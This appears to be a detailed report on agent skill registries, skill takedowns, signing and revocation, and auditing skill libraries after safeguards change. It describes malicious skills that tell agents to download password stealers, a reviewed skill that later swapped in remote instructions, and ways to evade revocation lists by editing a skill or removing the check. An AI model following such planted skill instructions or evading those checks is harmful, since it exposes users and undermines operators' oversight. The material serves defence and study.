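If staff decide against the skill, they have several options. Tessl's *clawhub moderation*, a guide to ClawHub's staff commands, describes one that permanently removes a single version and makes the newest safe version the default. A ban hides every skill the author owns. *skills registry threat models* criticises registries that treat removing a version and banning an author as the same action, because a false alarm or a stolen account can then take down years of legitimate work. Banned authors can appeal to ClawHub,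 and staff can restore their hidden skills.

On skills.sh, how far a takedown goes depends on how badly a skill fails its checks. Vercel has Claude review each installed skill and review it again whenever its contents change. Skills that Claude flags disappear from search and rankings, but anyone with the direct address can still open their pages, which carry a warning. According to skills.sh, the site completely excludes skills that fail every audit by its partner companies. People can also report suspected malicious skills to Vercel's security team, according to the site's *Contact* page. None of these steps deletes the author's repository, so complete removal also requires action by the author or GitHub.

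Listings can also outlast the files they point to. In a post on Vercel's forum, *Why is a deleted skill still listed on skills.sh*, a user reported that a skill's page was still live after the skill had been renamed and the original no longer existed.

### Installed copies, forks and new names

OpenClaw's installer checks a community skill's status on ClawHub before installing or updating it, and refuses releases that ClawHub has blocked. For skills already installed, the guide gives an uninstall command that the user has to run and confirm. The update command covers only skills that came through ClawHub, not those the user installed directly from a Git repository.

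Other tools also leave this to the user. GitHub's *gh skill update* describes a command that downloads newer versions when someone runs it and skips any skill the user has pinned to a particular version. The skills.sh installer has separate commands for updating and removing skills, according to its documentation on Mintlify. At the marketing firm, a takedown would therefore leave `profile-contacts` on the agent's list, and the new colleague might never hear about the takedown.

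Public forks, which are copies of a repository under other accounts, also survive on GitHub when the owner deletes the original. Under GitHub's copyright policy, complainants are generally expected to identify each fork they want removed. A mirror site has its own operator and reporting process. Each public copy may therefore need a separate report, and outsiders can't find the private ones. A removal at the source, like a correction, may never reach the copies that people keep inside their own projects.

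Someone can also upload the same skill again. ClawHub prohibits authors from repeatedly uploading removed content without fixing it, or from switching accounts to avoid a ban, but its staff can enforce these rules only if they recognise the skill. A model can rewrite and rename a page of instructions in seconds, so neither the text nor the name would match the removed version. *skills registry threat models* warns about registries that reserve a deleted skill's name for a fixed period, such as 90 days, and then let anyone claim it. An agent that tracks its skills by name could then download a stranger's files as an update.

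### How common harmful skills are

Most of what is known about the prevalence of harmful skills comes from Jiang and colleagues' *HarmfulSkillBench*, whose survey of ClawHub and Skills.Rest ran until March 18, 2026. The table shows the survey's findings. About a quarter of the harmful skills broke more than one policy, so a skill can appear in several rows.

| | ClawHub | Skills.Rest | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
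| Skills examined | 26,629 | 71,811 | 98,440 |
| Judged harmful | 2,355 (8.84%) | 2,503 (3.49%) | 4,858 (4.93%) |
| Cyberattacks | 283 | 851 | 1,134 |
| Privacy violations | 615 | 347 | 962 |
| Fraud and scams | 619 | 307 | 926 |
| Financial advice without safeguards | 469 | 396 | 865 |
| Platform abuse, such as fake engagement | 507 | 225 | 732 |
| Weapons | 3 | 21 | 24 |

The totals include 1,683 skills for professional fields such as medicine and finance, and a registry would have little reason to remove many of them. One calculates the risk of death for intensive-care patients. Jiang and colleagues describe it as professionally written and based on published medical work, but count it as harmful because it does not require a clinician to check the result.

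The counts for rare categories are especially uncertain. The model that scored the skills flagged 24 for weapons and 46 for election interference. The researchers' test of refusals needed ten skills per category, but they used only one of the flagged weapons skills and none of the election ones, so most of the flagged skills in these categories were probably poor examples of the harm.

At the time, ClawHub scanned for malicious links, prompt injection (text that hijacks an agent's instructions) and known malware, and Skills.Rest advertised automated scans and manual review. Jiang and colleagues argue that neither registry checked whether a skill's openly stated purpose broke AI companies' usage policies. They suspect that ClawHub's higher rate has more to do with how it accepts and publishes skills than with its scanning, but they did not test this.

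ClawHub's current rules cover much of what the survey found there, including fraud, invasive data collection and fake engagement. These rules allow its staff to remove a skill for its purpose alone. The rules of skills.sh are looser. Vercel instructs its reviewing model to allow skills that teach hacking, and to check whether a user could read the skill and understand what it will do. Many of the cyberattack skills in the survey might pass that test. One example in the paper openly explains how to crack passwords with well-known tools that professional security testers also use.

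### What happened when researchers reported skills

Registries have responded well to reports of malware. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 98,380 skills from two indexes, Skills.Rest and skillsmp.com. They ran the suspicious ones in a sealed-off environment and confirmed that 157 were malicious. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

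Jiang and colleagues also reported the harmful skills they identified, but say only that the registries removed "some" of them. The contrast suggests that registries are less willing to remove harmful skills than malicious ones, but the evidence is weak. The list of harmful skills was about thirty times as long, and a model's judgement of a skill's purpose is easier to dispute than a recording of a skill stealing passwords.

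Attackers returned quickly during ClawHub's first wave of malware. OpenSourceMalware's *clawdbot skills ganked your crypto* found 28 malicious skills from January 27–29, 2026, and another 386 from the three days after January 30. Koi Security, which first reported on the ClawHavoc campaign, listed 341 skills, and the count later reached at least 1,184, tied to twelve accounts. On February 3, ClawHub removed a skill called `clawhub` that posed as the site's official tool, but Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* found a variant called `clawdhub1` still available, with nearly 100 installations.

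ClawHub then introduced its malware scanning, and the early skills disappeared or received warnings. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, looked at the site again between February and May and found five unblocked malicious skills. Two of them reused ClawHavoc's method. They included instructions for the agent to complete a setup step on another website, and that step installed password-stealing software. The security company JFrog had publicly described another of the five in March, but people could still download it in mid-May. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

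One of those five, `letssendit`, suggests that OpenClaw will act on more than malware. It had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency to launch a new token. The skill's operator bought the token first, at the lowest price, and could later sell it to outsiders. Unit 42 considered this fraud. But the operator also took advantage of the people who installed the skill, so the case doesn't show how OpenClaw would treat a skill that harms only third parties.

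The fastest takedown, in August 2026, still came after many installations. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes an attacker who copied the code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published it under a nearly identical name on July 2. The copy's skills began gaining installations on skills.sh while they were still harmless. On July 11 the attacker added a setup document that told agents to download and run a password-stealing program. The skills trended on the site that day and again later in July.

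Zenity Labs noticed the malicious skills late on August 1. Vercel and GitHub removed the listings and repositories within 12 hours of its report, but the malicious version had been available for about three weeks. The same attacker's two packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python software, were each caught within two hours. The skills' install counters totaled 1.7 million, but this is not the number of victims, because one person could install several of the skills and some installations came before July 11.

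Zenity Labs points out that copies of the instructions may remain in other repositories and on users' machines. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that users had to remove the skills themselves. Even that may not be enough, because Unit 42 describes earlier malicious skills that scheduled a task on the user's computer, which kept running after the skill was gone.

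Shutting down the server that the attacker controlled would stop every remaining Paperclip copy from fetching the password-stealing program. This would not work against a harmful skill that contains its whole procedure, such as `profile-contacts`, because it does not depend on a server.

### How much removal reduces spread

The case for takedowns is that people discover skills on marketplaces, and popular skills spread quickly. On July 11, the trending list's 24-hour count showed 46,600 installations for the six leading Paperclip copies. Agents use marketplaces too, and *skills registry threat models* explains that some can search a registry and install what they find without asking the user. Someone who wants a list of sales leads could end up with `profile-contacts` this way, and removing the listing would prevent that.

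People do download harmful skills, so taking one down can prevent further downloads. On ClawHub, the median harmful skill had 261 downloads, compared with 229 for other skills. Only 2.2% of harmful skills had no downloads, compared with 12.6% of the others.

A simple estimate of the installations prevented is

P = r × (T − t) × (1 − s)

where r is the number of installations a day, T is the day on which people would have lost interest anyway, t is the day of removal, and s is the share of would-be users who find another copy or a similar skill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a skill gains 10 installations a day for 100 days. If the registry removes it on day 22 and half of the later users find a substitute, the takedown prevents 390 of the 1,000 installations. Removal on day 2 would prevent 490. If nine in ten users found a substitute, even the early removal would prevent only 98.

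The value of s probably differs between malicious and harmful skills. Nobody looks for another copy of a password stealer after its listing is removed, so the attacker has to start attracting victims all over again. Someone who wants a contact scraper may search elsewhere, ask a friend for the folder or have a model write a new one. They need only one copy, while the attacker needs a steady supply of new installations. Takedowns therefore work best on users who weren't specifically looking for a harmful skill, or who would give up after one failed search.

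Banning authors is also less effective against harmful skills than against malicious ones. Twelve accounts were behind more than a thousand ClawHavoc skills, and Liu and colleagues traced over half of the 157 malicious skills in their study to a single actor. But the 2,355 harmful skills on ClawHub came from 1,626 accounts. The most prolific 1%, about 16 accounts, had published 10.6% of them, so a registry that banned all 16 would still have nearly 90% of its harmful skills.

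Skills with lawful uses are even harder to deal with, because removing them also takes them away from legitimate users. A security teacher and someone breaking into online accounts may want the same password-cracking skill. ClawHub allows security tools intended for authorised work, so an author can often keep a skill listed by describing it more carefully, perhaps with little change to its instructions. Stricter rules would catch more harmful skills but also push legitimate users towards private repositories, where no registry can review what they share.

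Users can also abuse reports. Some sites hide a skill after enough users report it, and limit how many open reports each user can have. *skills registry threat models* notes that if reports about hidden skills stop counting towards the limit, a few accounts can hide as many skills as they like. A registry that responds faster to reports therefore also needs a way to restore skills that were wrongly hidden.

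### What the law requires of hosts

The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services that operate in the EU, including those based elsewhere, to give people an easy electronic way to report illegal content. The host must consider each notice promptly and fairly, and tell the sender what it decided. A sufficiently precise notice can establish that the host knows about the content. The host can then lose its protection from liability if it does not quickly remove illegal material or block access to it. The Act does not require hosts to monitor everything their users upload.

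This procedure, known as notice and action, applies to a registry that stores skill files for their authors. The Act's treatment of an index that only links to files elsewhere is less clear. The duty covers only illegal content, and a skill can break Anthropic's or OpenAI's usage policy without breaking any law. Collecting personal details in bulk may violate EU data protection law, but a scraper can also have lawful uses, so a registry could reasonably hesitate to remove `profile-contacts`. Even if it removed the skill, the Act would not require it to track down copies on other people's computers.

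In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects hosts from most civil claims over what their users post. Copyright is an exception, because hosts generally keep their protection only if they remove infringing material after a valid notice. ClawHub has a separate form for copyright complaints, which OpenClaw says staff review by hand. An author whose skill was copied therefore has a clearer route to a takedown under US law than a person whose contact details a skill collects.

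## Could signing and revocation recall a skill that is already installed?

Signing and revocation could stop many agents from loading an installed skill, but the file would remain, and a determined user could still run it. Revocation means sending agents an instruction to stop loading a skill that people already have. The Agent Skills standard has no way to send this instruction, so in late 2026 recall works best for skills that a company manages centrally for its own staff.

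### Hashes, signatures, pins and provenance records

A file's hash changes if anyone alters the file, so two copies with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical. Software can hash every file in a skill's folder, then hash the list of results to get a single hash for the whole skill. That hash does not show who made the skill or what it does.

A digital signature links a skill's code to a publisher's key. The publisher signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* describes a working example, in which each skill folder contains a separate signature file that covers everything else in the folder. The format comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and builds on Sigstore, a system for signing open-source software. NVIDIA describes its skill signing as a public experiment.

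A valid signature shows that the holder of a key signed exactly these files. NVIDIA warns that it does not prove a skill is safe, and *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about intent. If the employee had signed `profile-contacts` in February, the signature would still match the following January, whatever the provider had decided about bulk collection in between.

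Whether NVIDIA's check catches an added file depends on its settings. By default, it should fail if someone has added an unsigned file to the folder, and the guide recommends this strict setting for production. But the sample commands in NVIDIA's announcement use an option that ignores unsigned files, so if a user copies them, the check could pass even though someone has added a script to the folder.

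Version pinning keeps an installed skill on one chosen version. GitHub (2026) lets users pin a skill to a named release or to an exact state of the repository. It also lets publishers make releases that nobody, including the repository's administrators, can alter. Pinning blocks good updates as well as bad ones.

A provenance record shows where a skill came from. GitHub's installer writes the source repository, version and hash into SKILL.md, so the record stays with the skill when people copy it. The record does not identify the model that wrote the skill, and anyone who can edit the file can change it.

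Writing the record into SKILL.md also changes that file, so a signature made over the original folder should no longer match. ClawHub can similarly change a skill folder's fingerprint by adding a generated information card, and OpenClaw does not reject an installed skill for that change alone. A revocation system would need a precise rule for which parts of a folder to hash, or two installations of the same skill could have different fingerprints.

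| Measure | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | Two copies are identical | Who made them and whether they are safe |
| Signature | The holder of a certain key signed these files | Who that person is and whether the skill is safe |
| Version pin | The agent stays on the version the user chose | Whether anyone has since found that version harmful |
| Provenance record | The stated source and version | Whether the statement is true, unless a trusted party signed it |

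### Signatures from strangers

A signature is most useful when people know who owns the key. Li and colleagues found that no marketplace ties publication to a verified identity. During the ClawHavoc malware campaign, ClawHub accepted uploads from any account more than a week old. One account published 677 of the malicious skills, and before it did, nothing distinguished it from an honest newcomer's account.

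Signatures would help a registry find everything signed with one key, but a banned publisher could create another key as easily as another account. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes, as future work, a system modelled on Sigstore. Publishers would sign by logging in through an identity provider, and a public log would record each publication. This would make publishers easier to trace, although someone can still use an online account under a false name.

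Verifying publishers' identities would do less to stop harmful skills than to stop malware. The employee who made `profile-contacts` may regard it as a normal sales tool and be willing to publish it under their own name.

### How a revocation system could work

Several research designs include parts of a revocation system. In *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (2026), a credential records a skill's hash and the model version used to test it, and the checking software confirms that nobody has revoked the credential. *InterSAGE* (2026) checks a skill's credential for expiry and looks it up in a revocation list or status service. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) ties an agent's certificate to its model and to the hashes of its skills, so changing a skill invalidates the agent's access.

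These credentials name the model that runs the skill. An inherited skill would also need a manifest, a signed description of its origin, that names the model that wrote it:

| Manifest field | Entry for `profile-contacts` | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | The employee's public key | A registry that checks identities |
| Author model | Model A and its version number | Model A's provider |
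| Safeguard version | The safeguards in force in February | Model A's provider |
| Contents | A hash of the whole folder | Anyone who recalculates it |
| Source | The registry address and release number | The registry |

The author-model and safeguard fields are the hardest to trust because the employee could enter anything in them. Model A's provider could sign a record each time the model writes a skill, but the record would no longer match the text once the employee edited it. The employee could also paste the text into a new file and leave out the record.

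The second part of the system is a revocation list, which contains the hashes of withdrawn skills, an issue number, an expiry date and the signature of whoever maintains it. The issue number lets the client (the agent program that loads skills) reject an older list that someone has substituted for the current one. The client loads skill k only if

V(k) = 1 and H(k) ∉ R and t < t_exp

where V(k) is 1 if the manifest's signature is valid and its hash matches the folder, H(k) is that hash, R is the set of revoked hashes, t is the current time and t_exp is the list's expiry date.

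The list would be small enough for the client to download whole and check locally. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so a list of 50,000 skills would take about 1.6 megabytes. Checking locally would also protect privacy, since asking a server about each skill would reveal what the user had installed.

The system also needs a rule for when the client can't reach the revocation list. If the client loads skills anyway, anyone who blocks the connection can defeat the check, but if it refuses, a network fault stops legitimate work. As a compromise, the client can use the last list it downloaded until that list expires. With a seven-day limit, a disconnected laptop could keep loading a newly revoked skill for up to a week, after which it would load no skills until it reconnected.

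The safeguard field would allow a broader rule, such as holding for review every skill written before the June update. That could catch harmful skills nobody had reported, but it would also stop harmless ones, such as old skills for formatting invoices. Deciding which skills to revoke requires an audit.

### Revoking `profile-contacts`

Suppose the employee signed the folder in February and the public registry adds the folder's hash to the revocation list in November. The new colleague downloads the team repository the following January. The agent program hashes the folder, finds a match on the list and leaves the skill out. Model B never receives the skill's name or description, so a request for a contact list cannot trigger it by accident.

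The same check would work on the laptop copy and on anything downloaded from the mirror site, because it depends on the folder's contents, not its location. Revocation could therefore work on copies that a takedown cannot reach.

All four copies would still exist after revocation. The colleague could paste the instructions into a chat, where model B might follow them, or run the script without an agent. Revocation also cannot retrieve spreadsheets the skill has already produced.

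A revocation can take time to reach an agent that is already running. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) describes a program that verifies each skill's signature at startup, rejects any skill that causes an error, and then keeps the same set of skills for the rest of the session. If that program also used a revocation list, it would apply a new entry only after a restart.

### Ways around the list

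A client that does not check the revocation list would load the skill as usual. If the check were optional, this would probably be common, because clients already differ in how they treat the optional field `allowed-tools`. Skill authors can use that field to list the tools a skill may use, but the standard does not say what a client must do with it. According to Li and colleagues, Claude Code applies the field but Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, does not read it. Even if the standard required clients to check the revocation list, someone running open-source agent software could delete the check.

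*skills registry threat models* notes that most skills lack signed provenance. If clients accept unsigned folders, a user can evade revocation by deleting the manifest from `profile-contacts` and slightly changing its contents. Rejecting unsigned folders would prevent this, but it would also stop most existing skills from loading, including private ones that people wrote for themselves. A client could let users sign their own skills, but then the colleague could sign the edited scraper too.

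Even changing "collect" to "gather" in SKILL.md gives the folder a new hash, so it no longer matches the revocation list, although an agent would do the same thing with it. Many people would make such changes innocently while adapting the skill to their own work. An agent that rebuilt a withdrawn skill from its notes would also produce a folder with a new hash.

*The Decomposition Is the Fingerprint* (2026) proposes a fingerprint that stays similar when someone rewrites a prompt or renames a function. It compares a skill's parts separately, to distinguish reused code with a new purpose from new code with the same purpose. The scoring method still needs validation on skills that were not used to develop it.

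Approximate matching would catch more edited copies but also produce more false matches. A corrected `profile-contacts` that first checked whether each person had consented might share nearly all its text with the revoked version. The list's maintainer would have to set a similarity threshold, and people could keep rewriting the skill until it fell below that threshold.

These gaps matter less for malware, because its victims have no reason to edit the file or block the revocation list. Revoking a harmful skill, like taking it down, mainly stops people who are not determined to use it.

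### The record of web certificates and software packages

Web browsers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A website's certificate links its domain name to a public key, and the issuer revokes the certificate if, for example, someone steals the private key. Browsers used to check with the issuer's server that a certificate was still valid, but they usually opened the site anyway if the server didn't respond. An attacker who controlled the connection could therefore block the request, and the browser would usually accept the revoked certificate.

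Chrome stopped making these checks by default in 2012 and began distributing its own limited list of revoked certificates. In August 2025 Let's Encrypt, a large certificate issuer, stopped answering queries about individual certificates and now publishes lists of revoked ones. The industry also cut the maximum lifetime of a certificate from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and is due to cut it to 47 in March 2029.

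Skill signatures could expire as well. A registry might renew them every few months, and a skill it declined to renew would stop loading without a recall notice. But a useful skill could also stop loading because its author no longer maintained it. With a million public skills, renewal would have to be mostly automatic, so it would add little safety unless each renewal included a meaningful check.

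Browsers also had an advantage because a few companies make the ones most people use, so a decision by one company affects a large share of computers. Skills, by contrast, run on dozens of agent platforms, and users can install the same folder in several of them.

Package registries have relied more on warnings than on recall. When npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, removes a malicious package, copies already installed in projects stay there. Its `npm audit` command compares a project's packages with a list of known problems and suggests updates, but does not stop the project from running.

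Even this kind of warning is hard to provide for skills. JavaScript projects usually have a lockfile, which records the exact version and hash of each package. According to *skills registry threat models*, the equivalent for skills typically records only a name and version. Skills also have no registered type of package identifier, which warning tools would need to match a published alert with an installed copy.

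Package registries often protect existing users when a package is withdrawn. In 2016 a developer removed a tiny npm package called left-pad, and software projects around the world that depended on it stopped building. npm restored the package and later restricted authors' ability to remove their work. Cargo, the package manager for Rust, lets publishers "yank" a version so that new projects do not choose it, while projects that have already locked it can keep using it. A skill recall would have to interrupt existing users, which these rules were designed to avoid.

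### Skills that fetch their instructions from the web

A publisher could make a skill recallable without anyone else's cooperation by keeping the instructions on a website and distributing a skill that has agents fetch them. Deleting the page would disable every installed copy without a saved version of the page. But the publisher could also replace the page after reviewers had approved the skill.

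The company Air Security demonstrated this risk in June 2026. As Li and colleagues describe, its researchers got a skill accepted by a community repository's reviewers and advertised it on Instagram. The skill's files were harmless but sent agents to a documentation page that the researchers controlled. After the review, the researchers changed what the page delivered. The skill reached more than 26,000 agents.

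Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reports that every scanner tried had cleared the skill, and that its payload was harmless by design and collected only users' email addresses.

The skill's own files never changed, so a signature or hash would have matched throughout, and pinning the version would not have helped. Air Security also scanned 142,836 published skills and found that 17,822 of them, with a total of 6.7 million installations, referred to outside instructions that might change. Those skills are exposed to such changes, though most of their publishers may have no bad intentions.

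A publisher could keep the ability to withdraw a skill's instructions while giving up the ability to change them. The signed skill would contain the hash of the web page that holds the instructions, and the agent would reject any page that did not match. The publisher could withdraw the instructions by deleting the page, but would have to release a new version of the skill for each correction. This would do little about a harmful skill if its publisher did not want to withdraw it or its users had saved the page.

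### What exists in late 2026

In its October 2026 roadmap for the skill standard, Anthropic proposes versioned releases, a formal process for suggesting changes, and security guidance for people who write and install skills. The announcement does not list signing or revocation among the plans. Someone might be able to propose them through the formal process, and Li and colleagues argue that recalling installed copies requires a change to the standard.

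Some registries already use the word "revoked" in a narrower sense. In OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation*, it is one of several labels for a release that ClawHub has restricted on its public installation pages. OpenClaw also has a separate `verify` command that retrieves ClawHub's verdict on an installed version and returns an error if that version failed. A user who ran it before every session would have something close to a revocation check for skills from ClawHub.

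Automatic removal is also technically possible. docs.rs' *Module plugin_blocklist* documents a third-party library with a function that uninstalls plugins (packages that can include skills) no longer listed in their marketplace and records them as flagged. Marketplaces can drop a listing for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a change of name, so a client that used this function could also uninstall harmless plugins.

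### Recall in company accounts

Recall is most practical where an employer controls both the skill library and the accounts that use it. Anthropic's *Provision and manage skills for your organization* explains how owners of a Team or Enterprise account can give a skill to all staff. If they later choose "Remove from library", the skill disappears from everyone's skills list. Approved updates reach users automatically, so owners could also replace a faulty procedure with a corrected one.

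If the marketing firm had distributed `profile-contacts` this way, one person could have withdrawn it from the whole team in June. The copies on the employee's laptop and in the shared repository would have remained, and by default any staff member could have uploaded one as a personal skill. Owners can prevent such uploads by switching off user-created skills, but staff then lose a convenient way to save their own work.

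Pinning can interfere with recall here too. Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* advises companies that use skills through its API to pin versions in production. An unpinned agent switches to the latest version as soon as anyone in the workspace uploads it, so mistaken or malicious uploads spread as quickly as corrections. To withdraw a pinned skill, administrators have to find and change the agents that use it.

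OpenAI also lets administrators disable up to 25 plugins at once across a ChatGPT workspace, according to its *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*. If they disable only an app that a plugin uses, OpenAI notes that skills that do not depend on the app may remain. According to OpenAI's *Skills in ChatGPT*, the workspace's skill permissions may not cover other products, including Codex. A company that removed a skill from ChatGPT might therefore still have it in its coding agents.

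Sessions in progress can also keep a skill after its removal. OpenClaw's personal skill library lets users share skills with teammates, and when a skill is removed from it, any version that someone has already selected for a session stays available there. To stop the skill immediately, an administrator would have to end or update those sessions as well.

### Central control over files that people own

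Recall is harder to justify on a personal computer, because the user owns the file. In 2009 Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and *Animal Farm* from customers' Kindles after learning that the seller had no right to sell them. Amazon refunded customers, but many objected to a shop remotely deleting files from their devices, and its chief executive apologised. Blocking a skill from loading is less intrusive than deleting it, since the owner can still read the file and appeal against the block.

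Mistaken revocations would also do more harm than mistaken takedowns, which leave existing users with a working copy. If the error rate in Jiang and colleagues' hand-checked sample held across their survey, revoking every skill the survey classed as harmful would disable roughly 1,200 harmless ones, possibly in the middle of someone's work.

Whoever controls the list could also misuse it. A company might block a competitor's skills, or a government might demand the removal of lawful security tools. Anyone who stole the signing key could disable skills on every system that uses the list. The maintainer could reduce these risks by requiring two organisations to sign each update, publishing the reason for every entry and offering a quick appeal. Users could also choose among several lists, though someone who wanted to keep a harmful skill would choose one that allowed it.

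An automatic block is easiest to justify for confirmed malware. For a skill like `profile-contacts`, a warning with an override would leave the owner in control and still reach the new colleague, who may not know the provider forbids the practice. An employer can reasonably remove the override on its own accounts.

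## How can an operator audit an old skill library after safeguards change?

An operator, meaning whoever runs the agents and controls their skill library, has to check each saved skill against the new policy. Automatic screening shortens the work, but people still need to review the doubtful skills and a sample of the rest. An audit would run in this order:

1. List every skill and every copy of it.
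2. Find out which model wrote each skill, and when.
3. Screen all the skills against the new policy.
4. Test the doubtful ones in a sandbox.
5. Keep, rewrite, restrict or delete each skill.
6. Trace the skills that agents derived from any deleted ones.

### What should trigger an audit

An operator cannot rely on Anthropic's automatic scan for Enterprise accounts to trigger an audit. According to Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning*, Claude reviews a third-party skill when someone uploads or edits it. According to Anthropic's enterprise guide, the scan does not cover skills that were in the account before the company switched scanning on, or skills added through the API. If a firm uploaded a skill like `profile-contacts` in February and nobody edited it, a policy change in June would not prompt another scan. Another scan might not flag the skill anyway, because the scan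 looks for hidden code, data sent to outsiders and attempts to tamper with Claude's safeguards, and `profile-contacts` contains none of these.

Li argues that an unchanging library still reflects what its authors originally thought to check, even as models, tools and safety rules change. The obvious times for an audit are when a provider changes its usage policy or safeguards, when the law changes, when a registry removes a skill the operator has installed, and when the operator switches models. Switching models matters even if no policy has changed, because the new model may carry out a skill that the old one refused. Operators may not hear about every safeguard update, so scheduling audits on fixed dates also helps.

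Anthropic's *Skills as institutional knowledge* says that when a company policy changes, the skills that implement it should change too, with the approval of the policy's owner. `profile-contacts` has no such owner, so someone has to go looking for the skill.

### Listing the skills and finding their authors

At the marketing firm, the list would have to cover the team repository, the company account, each laptop and the skills folder of every agent program. StepSecurity, a security company, documents a tool that lists the skills on a company's developer machines and shows where each skill came from, which agents can load it and whether it contains executable content. Reviewers can group identical copies by hash and read each version once. The firm can't delete the copies on the public registry and the mirror site, but it can record and report them.

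The next step is to find the skills that the affected model wrote, which often fails for lack of records. Anthropic advises companies to keep an internal register of each skill's purpose, owner, version, dependencies and latest evaluation, but that list does not include the model that wrote the skill. Suppose model A's provider announces that, before June, the model often wrote scraping skills without a consent check. If 120 of a firm's 1,000 skills came from model A in that period, a record of the author model would let the firm start with those 120. Without one, it has to review all 1,000. Repository dates help only a little, because they show when someone saved a file, which may be long after a model wrote it.

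A record of which model wrote each skill is most useful when the fault lies in that model. When a policy changes, a scraper written by a person or by another company's model may break the new rules just as badly. Reviewers can use the record to decide where to start, but not to rule out problems in the other skills.

### How accurate screening is

The best evidence on screening for harmful skills comes from the classifier that Jiang and colleagues used to survey registries. They gave GPT-5.4-Mini a table of policy categories and each skill's name, description and section headings. The model returned a risk score from 0 to 1 for each category the skill violated. They averaged three passes, took the highest category score as the skill's overall score, and set the threshold for harm at 0.60.

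Two people then labelled 500 skills by hand. At the chosen threshold, the classifier's *precision* was 0.74, meaning that 74% of the skills it flagged were harmful. Its *recall* was 0.92, meaning that it flagged 92% of the harmful ones. In a library of 1,000 skills with 50 harmful ones, it would find 46 and miss 4. Since 46 is 74% of about 62, it would also raise about 16 false alarms. Other thresholds give a different balance:

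| Threshold | Precision | Recall | Harmful skills found | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 48 | 2 | 22 |
| 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 46 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 38 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.28 | 14 | 36 | 2 |

*The last three columns apply each precision and recall to the imaginary library of 1,000 skills.*

Jiang and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.60 because it gave the best overall balance for counting harmful skills. An auditor whose staff will read every flagged skill might prefer 0.55, which finds two more harmful skills but also raises about six more false alarms.

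These figures overstate the classifier's recall. The labelled sample included only skills that scored at least 0.50, so harmful skills with lower scores were not counted as misses. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 skills score below 0.50 and 2% of those are harmful. That adds 18 harmful skills to the 50 already counted, so the classifier finds 46 of 68 and its recall drops from 92% to 68%.

The sample also contained 50 skills from each 0.05-wide score band, regardless of how many skills actually fall in each band. The published figures imply that about 48 of the 50 skills in the top band were harmful, compared with about 21 of the 50 in the band just above the threshold. If most of the flagged skills in a real library score a little over 0.60, more than half of the flags could be false.

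The classifier was not given the instructions or scripts. Leaving them out was a sensible way to limit the work for nearly 100,000 skills, but it is unnecessary for 1,000, so an auditor can have a model read each folder in full.

An operator can estimate how many harmful skills the screen missed by reading some of the skills that passed. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) did this after profiling 6,309 marketplace skills. Reviewers read every file in 140 randomly chosen skills that the system had rated benign and found no missed threats. With 95% confidence, fewer than about 2.1% of the benign-rated skills were threats. In the imaginary library, 938 skills would pass the screen. If reviewers read 140 of them and found nothing, up to 18 harmful skills could still plausibly remain.

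### What malware scanners add

An operator might run several existing scanners in the hope of better results. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Erichsen and colleagues compared three scanners on the latest versions of 67,453 ClawHub skills. VirusTotal checks files with about seventy antivirus engines, a static analyser looks for risky patterns in code and text, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which is partly based on a language model, assesses what a skill's instructions would allow an agent to do.

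At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of the skills, but 81.9% of those were flagged by only one. All three flagged the same 468 skills, or 0.69% of the total. Some disagreement is expected because the scanners examine different things. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub's own automated review had judged malicious, VirusTotal flagged 72.8%. SkillSpector flagged all 14 of the skills it had results for, which is 6.8% of the 206.

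Scanners can also lose accuracy on skills from sources they weren't trained on. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious SkillBench*, combined 13 public sources into a test set of 7,505 malicious and 2,235 benign skills. They trained three simple detectors on word or character frequencies and scored them by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for malicious and benign skills. The detectors scored between 0.882 and 0.932 when the training and test skills came from the same mix of sources, but between 0.653 and 0.665 on sources absent from the training data.

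The best detector still caught 95.6% of the malicious skills from unfamiliar sources, but it also flagged 62.4% of the benign ones. A company's private library would also be an unfamiliar source, and at that rate the detector would flag about 590 of the imaginary library's 950 harmless skills for review. Three off-the-shelf scanners did no better overall. Two rarely raised false alarms but caught at most 2.5% of the malicious skills, and the third caught 25.3% but flagged half of the benign ones. One of the three was SkillSpector with its language model switched off, so the test understates what the full product can do.

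Both studies mainly concern threats to the person who installs a skill. Koc and colleagues describe one exception, a browser skill that ClawHub judged malicious because it openly promoted bypassing CAPTCHAs and bot detection. They note that a registry can reasonably refuse to distribute such a skill even when malware scanners find nothing. An operator auditing for harmful skills needs to judge each skill's purpose in the same way, so a clean malware scan is little evidence that `profile-contacts` is harmless.

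### Using the newly patched model as auditor

An operator can apply a published policy with any capable model by putting the policy in the prompt, as Jiang and colleagues did. The newly patched model is an obvious candidate for auditor because it can read a whole folder in seconds and its training may reflect distinctions that the provider has not published.

A model may also flag a skill as harmful when asked to judge it, yet still help someone use it. All ten privacy skills in Jiang and colleagues' refusal test came from the set that GPT-5.4-Mini had flagged as harmful, but the model's average harm score on them was 0.95 when the user stated no aim. A single refusal would have capped the average at 0.90, so the model must have refused none. An operator should therefore ask the auditing model directly whether a skill breaks the policy, rather than assume the skill is acceptable because the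 model will run it.

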